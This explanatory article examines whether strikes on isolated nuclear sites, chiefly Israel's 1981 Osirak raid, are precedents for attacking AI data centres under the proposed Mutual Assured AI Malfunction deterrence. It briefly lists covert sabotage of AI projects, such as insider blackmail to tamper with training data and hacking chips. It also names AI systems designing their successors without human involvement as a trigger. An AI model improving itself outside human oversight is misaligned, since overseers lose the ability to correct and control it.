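# Strikes on isolated nuclear facilities as precedents for attacking AI compute

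## Why are strikes on nuclear sites compared with attacks on AI data centres?

Since the early 1980s, states have several times bombed other states' nuclear facilities to keep them from building nuclear weapons. Israel destroyed the Osirak reactor in Iraq in 1981 and the Al Kibar reactor in Syria in 2007. In June 2025, Israel and the United States attacked nuclear sites in Iran, including the uranium enrichment plants at Natanz and Fordow. These are among the few cases in which one country has bombed another to hold back its technology.

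Some strategists now expect states to threaten or carry out similar attacks on the data centres where rivals train their most advanced AI models. In September 2026 Jacob Stokes of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, urged US agencies to start assessing what intelligence they would need to justify military strikes on Chinese data centres, according to a South China Morning Post story quoted on the blog *Quick Luddite Notes*. Iranian drones had already hit Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain in March 2026, during an ordinary war. The Intercept (2026) called this the first deliberate attack on private-sector data centres in military history.

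The target in such plans is AI compute, which includes the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI models, and the data centres and power supply around them. CNAS (2025) describes amassing these chips as the current path to more capable AI. Training is the long computation that sets a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. It can occupy more than 100,000 chips at once, according to the Modern War Institute at West Point, which expects a single training run to draw up to a gigawatt of power, enough for a city. People compare a facility on that scale with a reactor largely because it is expensive and hard to move.

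### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

The best-known proposal in this area comes from Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), they start from the premise that a state with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses humans in nearly every domain, could dominate all the others. They argue that rivals would foresee this and sabotage the leading project before it succeeded, and that each state would hesitate to try because it expected sabotage. They call this form of deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

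MAIM involves a ladder of escalation. The lowest rungs are spying and the theft of model weights, followed by covert sabotage, such as blackmailing an insider to tamper with training data or hacking chips so that they fail more often. If these methods prove too weak, a state moves to open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants. Physical attacks on data centres or the power plants that feed them are above what the paper calls the kinetic threshold. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not recommend physical attacks. The trade publication Data Center Dynamics reported that they think such attacks are "likely unnecessary", though some leaders might contemplate them if the lower rungs failed.

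The trigger for disruption is deliberately vague. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later defence of the idea, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) name one activity that would clearly warrant disruption: a large fleet of AI systems designing their successors without human involvement. They expect states to settle other thresholds through talks, or through early acts of sabotage that show what a rival will not tolerate.

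### The advice to build in remote places

*Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building large AI data centres in remote areas because sabotage might one day include missiles, and an attack on a remote site "would not put cities into the crossfire". The advice is modelled on city avoidance, the Cold War principle by which the superpowers placed missile silos far from large populations.

The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, summarises the siting advice as building data centres where they "could be safely targeted without civilian casualties". This is hard to object to as a way to limit the damage if deterrence fails. But the prospect of civilian deaths is also one of the things that hold leaders back, so a strike that would kill few people is easier to order.

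Put as a chain of claims that evidence could support or break, the worry runs as follows:

1. Isolation lowers the expected deaths. Site isolation here means how far a facility lies from places where many civilians live. Expected deaths are the largest part of expected collateral harm, the deaths, injuries and contamination among civilians that a planner predicts before a strike.
2. Lower expected deaths make a strike likelier.
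3. The attacked state responds mildly, because it has buried few of its citizens and faces less pressure for revenge.
4. The strike delays the programme. Delay means the difference between when the programme reaches its goal after a strike and when it would have done so without one.

A site's isolation is only a loose guide to how many people a strike would kill, because distance protects people from blast and fire but does much less for those who depend on what the site supplies. A missile aimed at the power plant beside a remote data centre may cut off electricity to a distant town, and a cloud facility may serve banks and hospitals in several countries.

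Supporters of MAIM could argue that remote siting would make attacks less likely, even though a strike would kill fewer people. Deterrence requires a threat that the target believes its maker could bear to carry out. A government that would have to kill thousands of city-dwellers to stop a training run may be bluffing, and its rival may guess as much. If the same chips were in a desert, the threat would be believable, perhaps so believable that the rival would back down without being attacked. But the rival might not back down, because, as Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the research organisation RAND have objected, halting a programme harms a state about as much as losing it to an attack. One of those colleagues, Mazarr, doubts that the threat is usable at all, arguing in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds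 of relevant targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons.

The last two claims, about the victim's response and the delay, affect both the decision to attack and the result. A leader who expects a mild response and a long delay may order the attack even if both expectations are false, but the actual response and delay determine whether it achieves anything. *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by two other RAND researchers, Burdette and Demelash, examines what would push a state towards war over advanced AI. According to a passage quoted in the newsletter Import AI (2025), leaders might "roll the iron dice" if they feared ending up at an enemy's mercy and also believed that they could use force without setting off a general war. A low expected death toll would strengthen the second belief, but the belief could still be wrong. *Against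 racing to AGI* (2025) warns that firing missiles at a data centre would risk nuclear escalation, wherever the building stood.

### Why reactors make a better test than silos

City avoidance comes from the siting of missiles, and *AI Sovereignty* (2026) compares data centres that serve a military to the airfields and silos on Cold War target lists. But we can learn little from silos about whether isolation makes a strike easier to order, because no state is known to have attacked another's. Doing so would have meant starting a nuclear war against an opponent with other missiles left to fire, so the number of people living near a silo is very unlikely to have decided the matter.

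Nuclear facilities that are still under construction, or have not yet produced a weapon, are closer to the AI case. They are costly and fixed in place, they matter because of what they may produce later, and states have bombed them. Hendrycks and Khoja prefer this comparison. They liken MAIM to US efforts against Iran's nuclear programme because it relies on stopping a project early, whereas mutual assured destruction relies on retaliation.

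### The 2023 argument over Osirak

The comparison is older than MAIM. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, called in TIME magazine for an international moratorium on the largest training runs. If a country outside the agreement built a forbidden facility, the signatories should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike", a line that MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) quotes as a forerunner of the later proposal. (MIRI is the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded.)

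Some readers took the essay as a call for nuclear strikes. In a follow-up that circulated on online forums, Yudkowsky replied that the strikes would be conventional and that the nuclear risk lay in how the other side might respond. Yudkowsky conceded that most treaties bind only the states that sign them and that threatening a non-signatory would be extraordinary, but said there were precedents, citing Israel's raid on the unfinished Osirak reactor. Without that raid, Yudkowsky wrote, Iraq might well have had nuclear weapons when it invaded Kuwait in 1990.

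One forum commenter thought the raid had been the right decision but did not count it as a precedent, because no treaty had authorised it and it was not a lawful use of force. The commenter added that states had never signed an agreement to bomb whoever built a reactor, even though many experts had feared that nuclear weapons would spread much further than they did. Another participant pointed to Israel, India and Pakistan, which stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and built nuclear weapons without anyone attacking them for it. Someone replying conceded that the analogy was imperfect, because a treaty of the kind Yudkowsky wanted would treat the first superhuman AI as a point that nobody must ever reach, whereas the world has lived with each new nuclear power.

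The dispute was mostly about law, and the objectors had the stronger legal case. The commenter who denied the precedent did not challenge Yudkowsky's factual claim that the Osirak raid kept Iraq from getting a bomb. Yet any argument that uses Osirak to justify bombing something else depends mostly on that claim. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty from late 2025, still keeps "narrowly targeted airstrikes" as a last resort after diplomacy has failed.

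### Preventive and pre-emptive attack

The legal dispute depends on the distinction between pre-emptive and preventive attacks, which people blur in everyday speech. In a pre-emptive attack, the attacker believes that the enemy is about to strike and that striking first is better than waiting. In a preventive attack, the danger is further off, but the attacker would rather fight now than later, usually because the enemy is growing stronger. RAND's *Striking First* (2006), a study for the US Air Force, gives Israel's opening attack on Egypt in 1967 as the archetype of pre-emption and calls the Osirak raid a "classic preventive attack". International law accepts truly pre-emptive attacks as self-defence, but usually not preventive ones.

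By this standard MAIM is a doctrine of preventive strikes, even though Hendrycks and Khoja write of pre-emption. They would answer that a bid for total dominance through AI can itself count as an act of war, which would make the threat imminent. RAND treats pre-emptive and preventive attacks as ends of a continuum, which leaves room for this argument, but governments have yet to accept it. Wildeford and Delaney point out in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* that, for now, states see training an AI model as a normal activity and firing missiles at a data centre as unacceptable.

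In RAND's account, the case for striking first grows with the certainty of the threat and the military advantage of acting early, and weakens with the expected political damage. That damage can outweigh even a large military advantage, as in October 1973, when it led Israel to hold back from a pre-emptive attack on Egypt. Civilian deaths add to the political damage. If a site's isolation makes strikes more likely, it probably does so by reducing the expected deaths, and the effect will be small wherever fear of the threat outweighs all other considerations.

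### Two routes to a bomb

The number of people a strike on a nuclear site might harm depends on what the bombs would release, which depends on how the site produces its material.

In the enrichment route, engineers raise the share of uranium-235, the form of uranium that readily sustains a chain reaction. Natural uranium contains about 140 atoms of the heavier uranium-238 for each atom of uranium-235. Engineers convert the uranium into a gas, uranium hexafluoride, and pass it through a long series of centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders that each separate the two forms slightly. Weapons use roughly 90% uranium-235, or one heavy atom for every nine light ones. Before the 2025 strikes, Iran had reached 60%, or two heavy atoms for every three light ones. Nearly all the uranium-238 has been removed by that point, so 60% uranium needs little further enrichment for use in a weapon.

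The plutonium route requires a reactor, where some of the uranium-238 in the fuel absorbs neutrons and turns into plutonium. Workers later separate the plutonium chemically from the used fuel. Osirak and Al Kibar were reactors, while Natanz and Fordow are centrifuge plants.

The radiation risk from bombing a reactor depends heavily on whether it has started up. Fresh uranium fuel is only weakly radioactive, so an attack before start-up releases little radioactive material. Once the reactor goes critical, meaning that its fuel sustains a chain reaction, the splitting atoms leave behind intensely radioactive products such as iodine-131 and caesium-137. These build up as the reactor runs, and a bomb that breaks open the core can spread them over a wide area. A government that wants to destroy a reactor without this risk therefore has to attack before start-up. Centrifuge plants have no equivalent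 deadline because their main hazard is chemical. Their uranium hexafluoride reacts with moist air to form hydrogen fluoride, which is highly toxic but endangers mostly the people on or near the site. A data centre contains nothing comparable to a reactor core, though its batteries and generator fuel can burn.

### Four properties of a site

People who call a facility "isolated" or "hard to reach" often conflate four properties that affect an attacker in different ways. Two of these, distance from people and contamination if hit, largely determine the expected collateral harm. City avoidance concerns distance, but contamination can cancel the benefit of distance, since a running reactor in empty country may still threaten towns downwind.

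Burying a facility affects whether an attack on it works. The United States used B-2 bombers with GBU-57 bunker-buster bombs, as well as cruise missiles, against Fordow, Natanz and a third site at Isfahan (The Washington Times, 2026). Few states have anything similar, so burial also limits who could attack, but it does not indicate how many people live nearby.

Secrecy affects both whether a rival knows there is something to attack and how others judge the attack afterwards. Iraq had declared Osirak to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN body that inspects nuclear sites, while Syria had hidden Al Kibar. Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018) quotes a legal commentator who suggests that this difference made Israel's claim of self-defence more plausible in the Syrian case. The same passage calls Osirak "distant", meaning far from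 Israel, but distance from the attacker has no bearing on how many of the victim's civilians would die.

A gigawatt data centre is harder to hide on remote land than a small building because its power lines and cooling equipment are difficult to miss. Brookings, a Washington research institute, calls such facilities "costly to conceal and often physically vulnerable". Hendrycks and Khoja add that the facilities' size and heat make them hard to put underground, although Wildeford and Delaney think a determined military project might manage it.

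MAIM advises building data centres far from people. Hendrycks and Khoja also want rivals to be able to see one another's projects, and they warn against hardening them in ways that others could read as a drastic escalation. Burdette and Demelash instead favour data centres that are "dispersed, hardened, and redundant", so that no single strike could do enough damage to be worth ordering.

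## How did expected deaths shape the 1981 decision to bomb Osirak?

Osirak stood at the Tuwaitha Nuclear Research Centre, near Baghdad, a capital with millions of inhabitants. *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor may have fuelled Saddam's nuclear ambitions* (Daragahi, 2021) gives the distance as 17 km, while *Armed Israeli Aggression Against the Iraqi Nuclear Installations and Its Grave Consequences* (United Nations, 1983) puts it at about 25 km. Even at 25 km, a planner could not ignore the danger of fallout reaching the city.

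Israel chose a date that lowered the expected deaths. Its aircraft struck on Sunday, 7 June 1981, before the reactor had gone critical, which protected people in Baghdad. Israeli planners also assumed that the French and Italian technicians would be away from the site on a Sunday.

Osirak, also called Tammuz-1, was a 40-megawatt research reactor that France had sold to Iraq. Iraq said the reactor was for peaceful research, and IAEA inspectors had accounted for all the nuclear material in the country. Israel's government believed that Iraq would use the reactor to make bombs.

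Tuwaitha already held some radioactive material. According to the UN experts, a Soviet-built research reactor had operated there since 1967, and 38 irradiated fuel elements lay in the pool of a small French reactor beside Tammuz-1. Kroeger (1981), in *Recap of Israel's Attack on Iraq's Nuclear Reactor, June 7, 1981*, reported for the news agency UPI that the Israeli pilots deliberately left a nearby research reactor intact. They may have done so to avoid fallout, though the older reactor was also much less powerful and therefore less useful for making plutonium.

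### Iran's raid in September 1980

Iran had already bombed the nuclear centre at Tuwaitha on 30 September 1980, in the opening days of the Iran–Iraq War. Four F-4 Phantom jets crossed the border, and two of them dropped to low altitude and attacked. *Document Friday* (2012), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, repeats a magazine's unsourced report that two bombs hit the reactor's dome and bounced off. The CIA reported at the time that the aircraft had hit only secondary buildings. One Iranian pilot said that they might as well have dropped "a sack of rocks". According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), the head of Israeli army intelligence had urged Iran to bomb the reactor.

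Iran's raid disrupted the workforce more than it damaged the building. About 400 French scientists, technicians and engineers left Iraq. In a secret cable to Washington two days after the Israeli raid, Samuel Lewis, the US ambassador to Israel, described their departure as Iran's only "success". The cable, Lewis (1981), *Israeli Strike on Iraqi Nuclear Facility*, is the best contemporary evidence on how Israel reached its decision.

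Lewis was convinced, from hints and the sequence of events, that Israel had planned its own strike for the autumn of 1980 and called it off when the Iranians attacked first. The reactor could not start soon with the technicians gone, so he believed the Israelis put their plans "on ice" until the technicians returned in early 1981. If his inference is right, Israel felt more urgency the sooner it expected the reactor to start.

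### The cabinet debate

Menachem Begin, Israel's prime minister, had been pressing the Americans about the reactor for months. In July 1980 he spent an entire meeting with Lewis on his fear that Iraq would soon have nuclear weapons, and asked President Carter to stop shipments of enriched uranium. Israeli diplomats had been making similar appeals to France since 1975. The appeals achieved little, and in October 1980 the Israeli cabinet voted ten to six to approve an attack in principle.

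Opponents of the raid in the ministerial defence committee included the deputy prime minister, Yigael Yadin, the interior minister, Yosef Burg, and the education minister, Zevulun Hammer. Time's *Attack* reported that they feared for relations with the United States. The agriculture minister, Ariel Sharon, and the foreign minister, Yitzhak Shamir, supported Begin. The Jewish Virtual Library's *Israel's Wars & Operations*, which draws on participants' recollections, reports that about half of those who spoke in the cabinet's discussions were against the raid. They warned that it would unite the Arab world, damage the new peace with Egypt, and lead Europe and America to impose an embargo. They also feared that it would result in the destruction of Israel's own reactor at Dimona.

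The military was divided too. Rafael Eitan, the chief of staff, heard from officers of the general staff and military intelligence and found them evenly split. The website Weapons and Warfare, a weaker source, lists the heads of military intelligence and of the Mossad, Israel's foreign intelligence service, among the opponents.

Shimon Peres, who led the opposition Labour Party, wrote Begin a secret memo opposing the raid. *Israel's Attack on Osiraq* (Ford, 2005) quotes its warning that "what is intended to prevent can become a catalyst". Ford, a US Air Force officer who interviewed senior Israeli policymakers, adds that those of Begin's advisers who opposed the raid thought Iraq could not have enough material for a weapon before 1985.

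Almost all of these objections concern what other countries might do to Israel afterwards, and none concerns how many Iraqis the raid would kill. Perhaps the plan already kept that number low enough that nobody needed to raise it, or perhaps ministers gave little weight to deaths in an enemy country. The recollections, most of them published two decades later, do not show which explanation is right.

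Expected deaths entered the debate through the question of when the reactor would start. Eitan recalled that the cabinet heard France would be shipping 90 kg of enriched uranium fuel rods. Once the rods were in the reactor, an attack would risk fallout and mass civilian harm. This persuaded Yadin, a leading opponent who had reportedly threatened to resign over the plan, to support the raid.

### Did the danger of fallout restrain Israel or hurry it?

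Israel's government made its public case in a statement on 8 June, which is the text of the United Nations' *Letter dated 8 June 1981 from the Permanent Representative of Israel* (1981). The government said its sources had given two possible dates for the reactor's start-up, the beginning of July or of September 1981. It said that bombing the reactor after start-up would have spread lethal fallout over Baghdad and hurt "tens of thousands of its innocent residents". It added that no Israeli government could contemplate such an attack, so Israel would have had to watch while Iraq built its bombs.

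If the government meant this, the danger of fallout did restrain it from bombing a running reactor near a city. But the deaths it expected from a strike after the reactor started also made an earlier strike more attractive. A government considering a preventive strike can usually wait another month to see whether diplomacy works, because it will still be able to strike then. Begin believed that Israel was about to lose that option.

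Israel wrote its statement to justify a raid it had already carried out, so the statement is weak evidence of motive. Ambassador Lewis's cable is stronger evidence because it was private and he thought the decision "unfortunate". Lewis had no doubt that Eitan and Sharon had kept pressing Begin, arguing that fallout would soon make an attack impossible. He also understood that US analysts agreed with Israel that the reactor could start as soon as the remaining fuel arrived. He therefore found Begin's talk of "a very narrow window" credible, provided one accepted that an Iraqi nuclear capability within one to three years was an intolerable risk.

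Ford disputes the urgency, arguing in a summary on the History News Network that all the intelligence reaching Begin showed that Israel had time to deal with the reactor by other means. The 1985 estimate supports this, but it refers to when Iraq might have enough material for a bomb. The fallout argument depends on when the reactor would start, which was only weeks or months away. A government that accepted both estimates could still conclude that its last chance to bomb the reactor safely would come four years before Iraq could build a weapon. Ford's objection is stronger against the assumption that only bombing could stop the programme after start-up.

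The danger may have been smaller than Begin claimed. Richard Wilson, a Harvard physicist who inspected the ruins in December 1982, rejected the claim that an attack on the running reactor would have spread fallout over Baghdad. If Wilson was right, Israel could have waited longer to attack. But the prediction could have shaped the decision even if it was wrong, and Yadin's change of mind suggests that at least one minister took it seriously.

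The deadline was also flexible enough for Israel to move the date for diplomatic reasons. Israel aborted the mission once in May. According to a declassified note in The Times of Israel's *40 years after Iraq reactor raid, IDF reveals Ilan Ramon's fears*, Eitan then postponed it by a week from 31 May because Begin was about to meet the Egyptian president, Anwar Sadat. The prospect of fallout can explain why Israel wanted to act by the summer of 1981 but not why it chose that week.

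Israel faced this deadline because the reactor was close to Baghdad. If the reactor had been deep in the desert, Israel could have expected to bomb it after start-up without endangering a capital, and the ministers who wanted more time for diplomacy would have had a stronger case. A strike would have remained possible for longer but been less urgent. This complicates the claim that lower expected deaths make an attack more likely, at least for targets that become more dangerous to bomb over time.

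### The election

Israel's general election on 30 June 1981 gave Begin another deadline. In May he was trailing Peres in the polls, and he expected a Labour government to shelve the raid. Ford considers domestic political pressure the main reason Begin ordered it, because a success would show voters that he was decisive. Begin's approval rating rose by five percent in the week of the strike, and he won the election.

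The raid had been approved in principle in October 1980, and Begin risked losing the election if it failed. Both facts are evidence against treating it as mainly an election manoeuvre. Lewis thought that electoral considerations were "not totally absent", and suspected that the raid was also meant to warn Syria, which was then refusing to remove its anti-aircraft missiles from Lebanon. The election and the reactor's start-up were so close together that the date of the raid cannot show which mattered more. Even if the reactor was Begin's only concern, he had reason to attack before the election on 30 June, because a successor might not have done so.

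### The raid of 7 June 1981

Israeli planners first considered a commando raid. It would have needed more than 200 people, and the planners expected deaths among the commandos, the Iraqi guards and the many foreign scientists at the site. Ford quotes the historian Amos Perlmutter's judgement that an air strike carried the lowest risk to human life and would do the least damage to Israel in world opinion. The two risks were linked, because killing French and Italian scientists would have angered governments that Israel was still trying to persuade.

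Eight F-16s carrying the bombs and six F-15 escorts took off from Etzion air base in the Sinai. They flew for about an hour and a half at roughly 100 feet, crossing Jordanian and Saudi airspace. King Hussein of Jordan, on holiday at Aqaba, saw them pass and tried to warn Iraq, but the message apparently never arrived. Near the target the F-16s climbed, dived and released sixteen unguided 2,000-pound bombs in less than two minutes, and all the aircraft returned. Ford reports that fourteen bombs landed within 30 feet of the centre of the reactor structure. The UN experts counted at least three hits on the reactor building, and describe one bomb opening a hole in the containment and another passing through it to explode inside.

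The JC's *Israel's raid on Osirak* quotes a cable from the British ambassador in Baghdad that put the attack at 18.34 local time. It was a Sunday, and most of the 150 or so French and Italian technicians had the day off, as the Israelis had hoped. One of them, Jacques Rimbaud, watched from a nearby café terrace and told Kroeger that the Israelis had chosen the hour "perfectly to avoid maximum losses of human life". Sunday is a working day in Iraq, so the choice of day did little to protect Iraqi staff, though the evening hour may have helped them more. One scientist was working in an experimental hall when a bomb destroyed it, but survived.

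Daragahi reports that the strike killed at least ten Iraqi soldiers and one French civilian. Israel's statement of 8 June had said that no foreign experts were hurt, but within a week Israeli officials said that up to three people had died, one of them a French technician. A foreigner had died despite the Sunday timing, but the toll was far below the tens of thousands of casualties that Israel said it had feared from a later attack.

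### Condemnation with little punishment

On 19 June 1981, all fifteen members of the UN Security Council, including the United States and France, voted for *Resolution 487*. The Council strongly condemned the raid as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel not to repeat it. It also urged Israel to open its own nuclear facilities to IAEA safeguards, the inspections and accounting that Iraq had accepted. The Council said Iraq was entitled to "appropriate redress" but imposed no sanctions.

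The United States had supplied the F-16s on condition that Israel use them only in legitimate self-defence. The Reagan administration suspended delivery of further aircraft while it reviewed whether the raid had broken that condition. About a week later Richard Allen, the national security adviser, told Reagan that the law did not require a finding and that the matter was political. Alexander Haig, the secretary of state, proposed condemning Israel harshly but would "draw the line on punishment", according to the Wilson Center's *The Israeli Raid Against the Iraqi Reactor*. The suspension lasted several months, according to the Begin Center's *The bombing of the Iraqi nuclear reactor*.

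Yadin, Burg and Hammer had been right to expect American anger, but it did Israel little harm. The Wilson Center's account of the declassified papers links the softer US line partly to Lewis's cable, in which he reminded officials that Israel had given the previous administration clear warnings. The low death toll is not part of that explanation, but it may still have mattered, since Haig could hardly have advised against punishing Israel if the attack had contaminated Baghdad.

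The dispute lasted longer at the IAEA. In September 1981 its General Conference suspended technical assistance to Israel. A year later it rejected the Israeli delegation's credentials. The United States walked out and returned in February 1983.

The raid killed a French citizen and destroyed a showpiece of France's nuclear exports. France condemned it but kept its diplomatic channels to Israel open, and Ford reports that the flow of French technology and material to Iraq slowed but did not stop. Even so, the Duelfer Report, a US investigation of Iraq's weapons programmes, found that Iraq never managed to replace or rebuild the reactor (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *Osirak Revisited*, 2005). The CIA's *Implications of Israeli Attack on Iraq*, written in July 1981, had predicted that rebuilding would take several years even with willing suppliers, and that Saddam Hussein's public calls for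 an Arab nuclear weapon would make many suppliers unwilling. Whether the loss of the reactor slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb is disputed.

### Why Iraq did not strike back

Iraq took no military revenge on Israel. Saddam Hussein asked the world's governments to give the Arabs a nuclear deterrent, and Iraq put up barrage balloons around the ruined site. At the Security Council, Iraq accepted a compromise text instead of pressing for harsher terms and forcing the United States into an embarrassing veto. This undercut Arab calls to use oil exports as a weapon against Israel's supporters.

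The CIA's analysts wrote that Saddam's reaction to the strike was "governed largely by his concern over the war with Iran". Iraq wanted to use Arab anger at Israel to draw Syria and Libya away from Iran, and it was also improving its relations with the West. A new fight with Israel, some 600 miles away, would have helped with neither aim. This explanation does not depend on the small number of deaths, so Iraq's restraint after the strike gives little support to the argument about remote siting.

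The death toll of eleven probably made it easier for Iraq's government to defend its restraint at home, where some officials opposed even the compromise at the UN. But Iraq had such strong reasons to avoid a second war that it might have held back even after a raid that killed many more people. A state that was not already at war might have reacted very differently to the same death toll. Osirak therefore offers little support for the claim that a low death toll produces a mild response.

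### The Begin Doctrine

According to Israel Defense's *Operation Opera*, Israeli military intelligence had recommended blaming Iran for the raid, but Begin decided to announce it, asking, "What are we, thieves in the night?" The 8 June statement ended with a promise never to "allow an enemy to develop weapons of mass destruction against our people", a policy that became known as the Begin Doctrine. In a later CBS interview, quoted on the blog Crooks and Liars, Begin predicted that the raid would set a precedent for future Israeli governments.

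The precedent gained little legal acceptance. Begin presented the raid as self-defence, but the Security Council unanimously rejected that view, and the UN General Assembly later demanded that Israel withdraw its threat to repeat the attack. Some lawyers did defend the raid. Anthony D'Amato, an American scholar whom Ford cites, thought Israel could not claim self-defence but had acted lawfully on behalf of the international community.

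The doctrine proved more durable as a statement of Israeli policy. Israel bombed Syria's reactor in 2007, and Begin's public commitment had made it harder for any successor to tolerate such a project. The doctrine sets no limit on how many civilians a strike may kill, though the 8 June statement ruled out bombing a running reactor beside a large city.

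## Did the Osirak strike delay or speed up Iraq's bomb programme?

People who argue that bombing can hold back a dangerous technology cite Osirak more than any other case. In an assessment dated 17 August 1981, little more than ten weeks after the raid, the State Department's intelligence branch wrote that the bombing had set Iraq's nuclear research back "temporarily" by limiting its access to material and foreign help. The analysts, whom Daragahi quotes, added that it might also have increased Iraq's interest in eventually getting a bomb.

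Historians agree that nobody rebuilt the reactor, that Iraq started a secret programme to enrich uranium, and that it still had no nuclear weapon when the Gulf War stopped the work in January 1991. They disagree about what Iraq would have done if the reactor had survived. Any date for an Iraqi bomb after the raid is also hypothetical, because the war ended the programme first.

### The case for delay

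*Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981* (Fields, 2025) reports Israel's claim that the raid delayed Iraq's bomb programme by at least a decade. Ehud Barak, a former prime minister, later put the delay at up to 15 years. Many American officials came to agree that the raid had worked. Dick Cheney, the US defence secretary during the Gulf War, thanked the Israeli pilots in person for making the war easier.

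Kenneth Pollack, a former US National Security Council official, argued that the raid only set the programme back, but by enough to ensure that Saddam Hussein had no nuclear weapon in the Gulf War, and that sanctions and inspections then kept him from building one.

Jeremy Tamsett (2004) made the most detailed case that the strike delayed Iraq's bomb programme. He argued that losing the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to uranium enrichment, where it ran into supply, scientific and engineering problems it could not overcome. The political scientist Dan Reiter (2005), in *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*, calls Tamsett's case the best-argued defence of the raid but rejects its conclusion.

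The CIA's analysts took a similar view. In *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983), they wrote that the raid had removed Iraq's short-term options for getting bomb material until it could rebuild. They did not expect Iraq to produce such material before the 1990s without significant new foreign help, and they thought that even then it would depend on buying a large reactor abroad.

Iraq tried to replace the reactor but soon found it could not buy another, David Albright reports in *Iraq's Programs to Make Highly Enriched Uranium and Plutonium for Nuclear Weapons* (1997), which draws on his work as an inspector in Iraq and on Iraqi documents. Iraq approached companies in several countries about building a reactor underground, but Russian experts warned of huge costs. In 1985, by Iraq's account, it began Project 182, a secret plan for a 40-megawatt reactor inside a building that could withstand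 a direct missile hit. Such a reactor could have made 8–10 kg of plutonium a year. The project never got beyond design, and Iraq halted it in 1988.

The bombs were only part of the reason for this failure. Shafaq News' *Israeli Attack on Iraq's Osirak 1981* (2021), which reprints a briefing by the US National Security Archive, explains that the war with Iran kept European engineers from returning and left Iraq short of money.

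The enrichment route was slow. In the second half of 1981, Iraqi scientists chose electromagnetic isotope separation, or EMIS, as their main method. An EMIS machine sends a beam of charged uranium atoms through a magnetic field, which bends the path of the lighter uranium-235 more sharply than that of uranium-238, so the two land in different collectors. The United States had used this method to enrich the uranium for the Hiroshima bomb and later published much of the technology. Iraq could also buy the main equipment without breaking export controls.

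Iraq did not sign a contract for its first plant to produce enriched uranium, at Tarmiya north of Baghdad, until 1987. By August 1990 the plant was at least a year behind schedule. Albright estimates that it could not have produced its first 15 kg of weapon-grade uranium, about enough for one bomb, before 1992, eleven years after the raid. If Osirak could have supplied enough plutonium for a bomb in much less time than that, the raid caused a real delay.

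### Could Osirak have produced the plutonium?

Reiter doubts that Iraq could have used the Osirak reactor to make plutonium for a bomb. He argues that the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium, that inspectors would probably have noticed any attempt, and that France would then have cut off the fuel.

Iraq had first asked France for a gas-graphite reactor, which could have made enough plutonium for five to eight warheads a year. France instead sold it a research reactor that used ordinary water, a type that has few neutrons to spare for turning uranium-238 into plutonium. Iraqi engineers could have made plutonium in it by putting extra uranium into the core and surrounding the core with a uranium "blanket".

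Estimates of how much this would have yielded differ widely. The table lists figures that Reiter collected and how long it would take to produce 5 kg at each rate. An atomic bomb needs at least that much, and the Iraqis may not have been able to build one that worked with so little.

| Source of estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| CIA, 1983, without a blanket | 1 kg | 5 years |
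| Iraqi scientists, 1979 | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| French estimate | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israeli estimate | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| CIA, 1983, with a blanket | up to 10 kg | 6 months |
| Tamsett, 2004 | 25 kg | 2.4 months |

The US Congressional Research Service was more sceptical than any of these. It thought Iraq would most likely need 10 to 30 years to produce enough material for one bomb, even if it evaded every inspection.

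The CIA's two figures may explain why the estimates are so far apart. A uranium blanket around the reactor core could have raised plutonium output tenfold, but the CIA strongly believed that Iraq would have struggled to build one without the IAEA or the French noticing. Iraq therefore probably couldn't have made plutonium both quickly and secretly.

Any attempt to make plutonium for a weapon at Osirak would have involved a lot of visible work. Reiter cites an estimate that producing enough for one weapon would have required about 1,200 movements of highly radioactive rods, each up to a metre long and weighing up to 20 kg, in and out of the reactor pool. French technicians would have been on site continuously, filing daily reports, and IAEA inspectors would have visited as often as every two weeks.

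Critics of the inspections replied that Iraq had kept IAEA inspectors out for a few months in 1980, after the Iranian raid, saying the site was unsafe. It could also have used wartime blackouts to blind the cameras. Reiter answers that some French technicians stayed throughout those months and that the IAEA later accounted for all the fuel.

His argument about inspections has two weaknesses. He assumes that the IAEA would have installed cameras in the reactor, but the agency had not yet settled the detailed arrangements when Israel attacked. The agreement with France also gave French technicians access only until 1989, so Iraq could have waited for them to leave.

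Iraq would have found its reliance on French fuel harder to get around. Making plutonium at full speed would have taken more fuel than normal operation. The CIA expected it to use six core loads instead of the usual three or four. France would have noticed the extra orders even if inspectors had seen nothing at the site. The argument therefore depends on whether France would have been willing to offend a rich customer. Reiter thinks it would have been, because France had refused to sell the graphite reactor and later declined to rebuild Osirak, even though Saudi Arabia had agreed to help pay.

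France had also been trying to change the fuel. The original contract promised uranium enriched to 93%, which can be used in a bomb. In the late 1970s French engineers developed a fuel called Caramel, eventually enriched to only 7%. It could run the reactor but could not be used in a weapon, and it was less suited to making plutonium. Iraq refused it, and in 1980 France delivered about 12 kg of the 93% fuel. Six months after the raid, the French government decided to supply only Caramel for a rebuilt reactor.

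Reiter finds no solid evidence that the raid caused France's switch, though supporters of the raid could count the switch as one of its benefits. He suggests that France might have switched anyway under François Mitterrand, who became president a few weeks before the raid and wanted tighter controls on nuclear exports.

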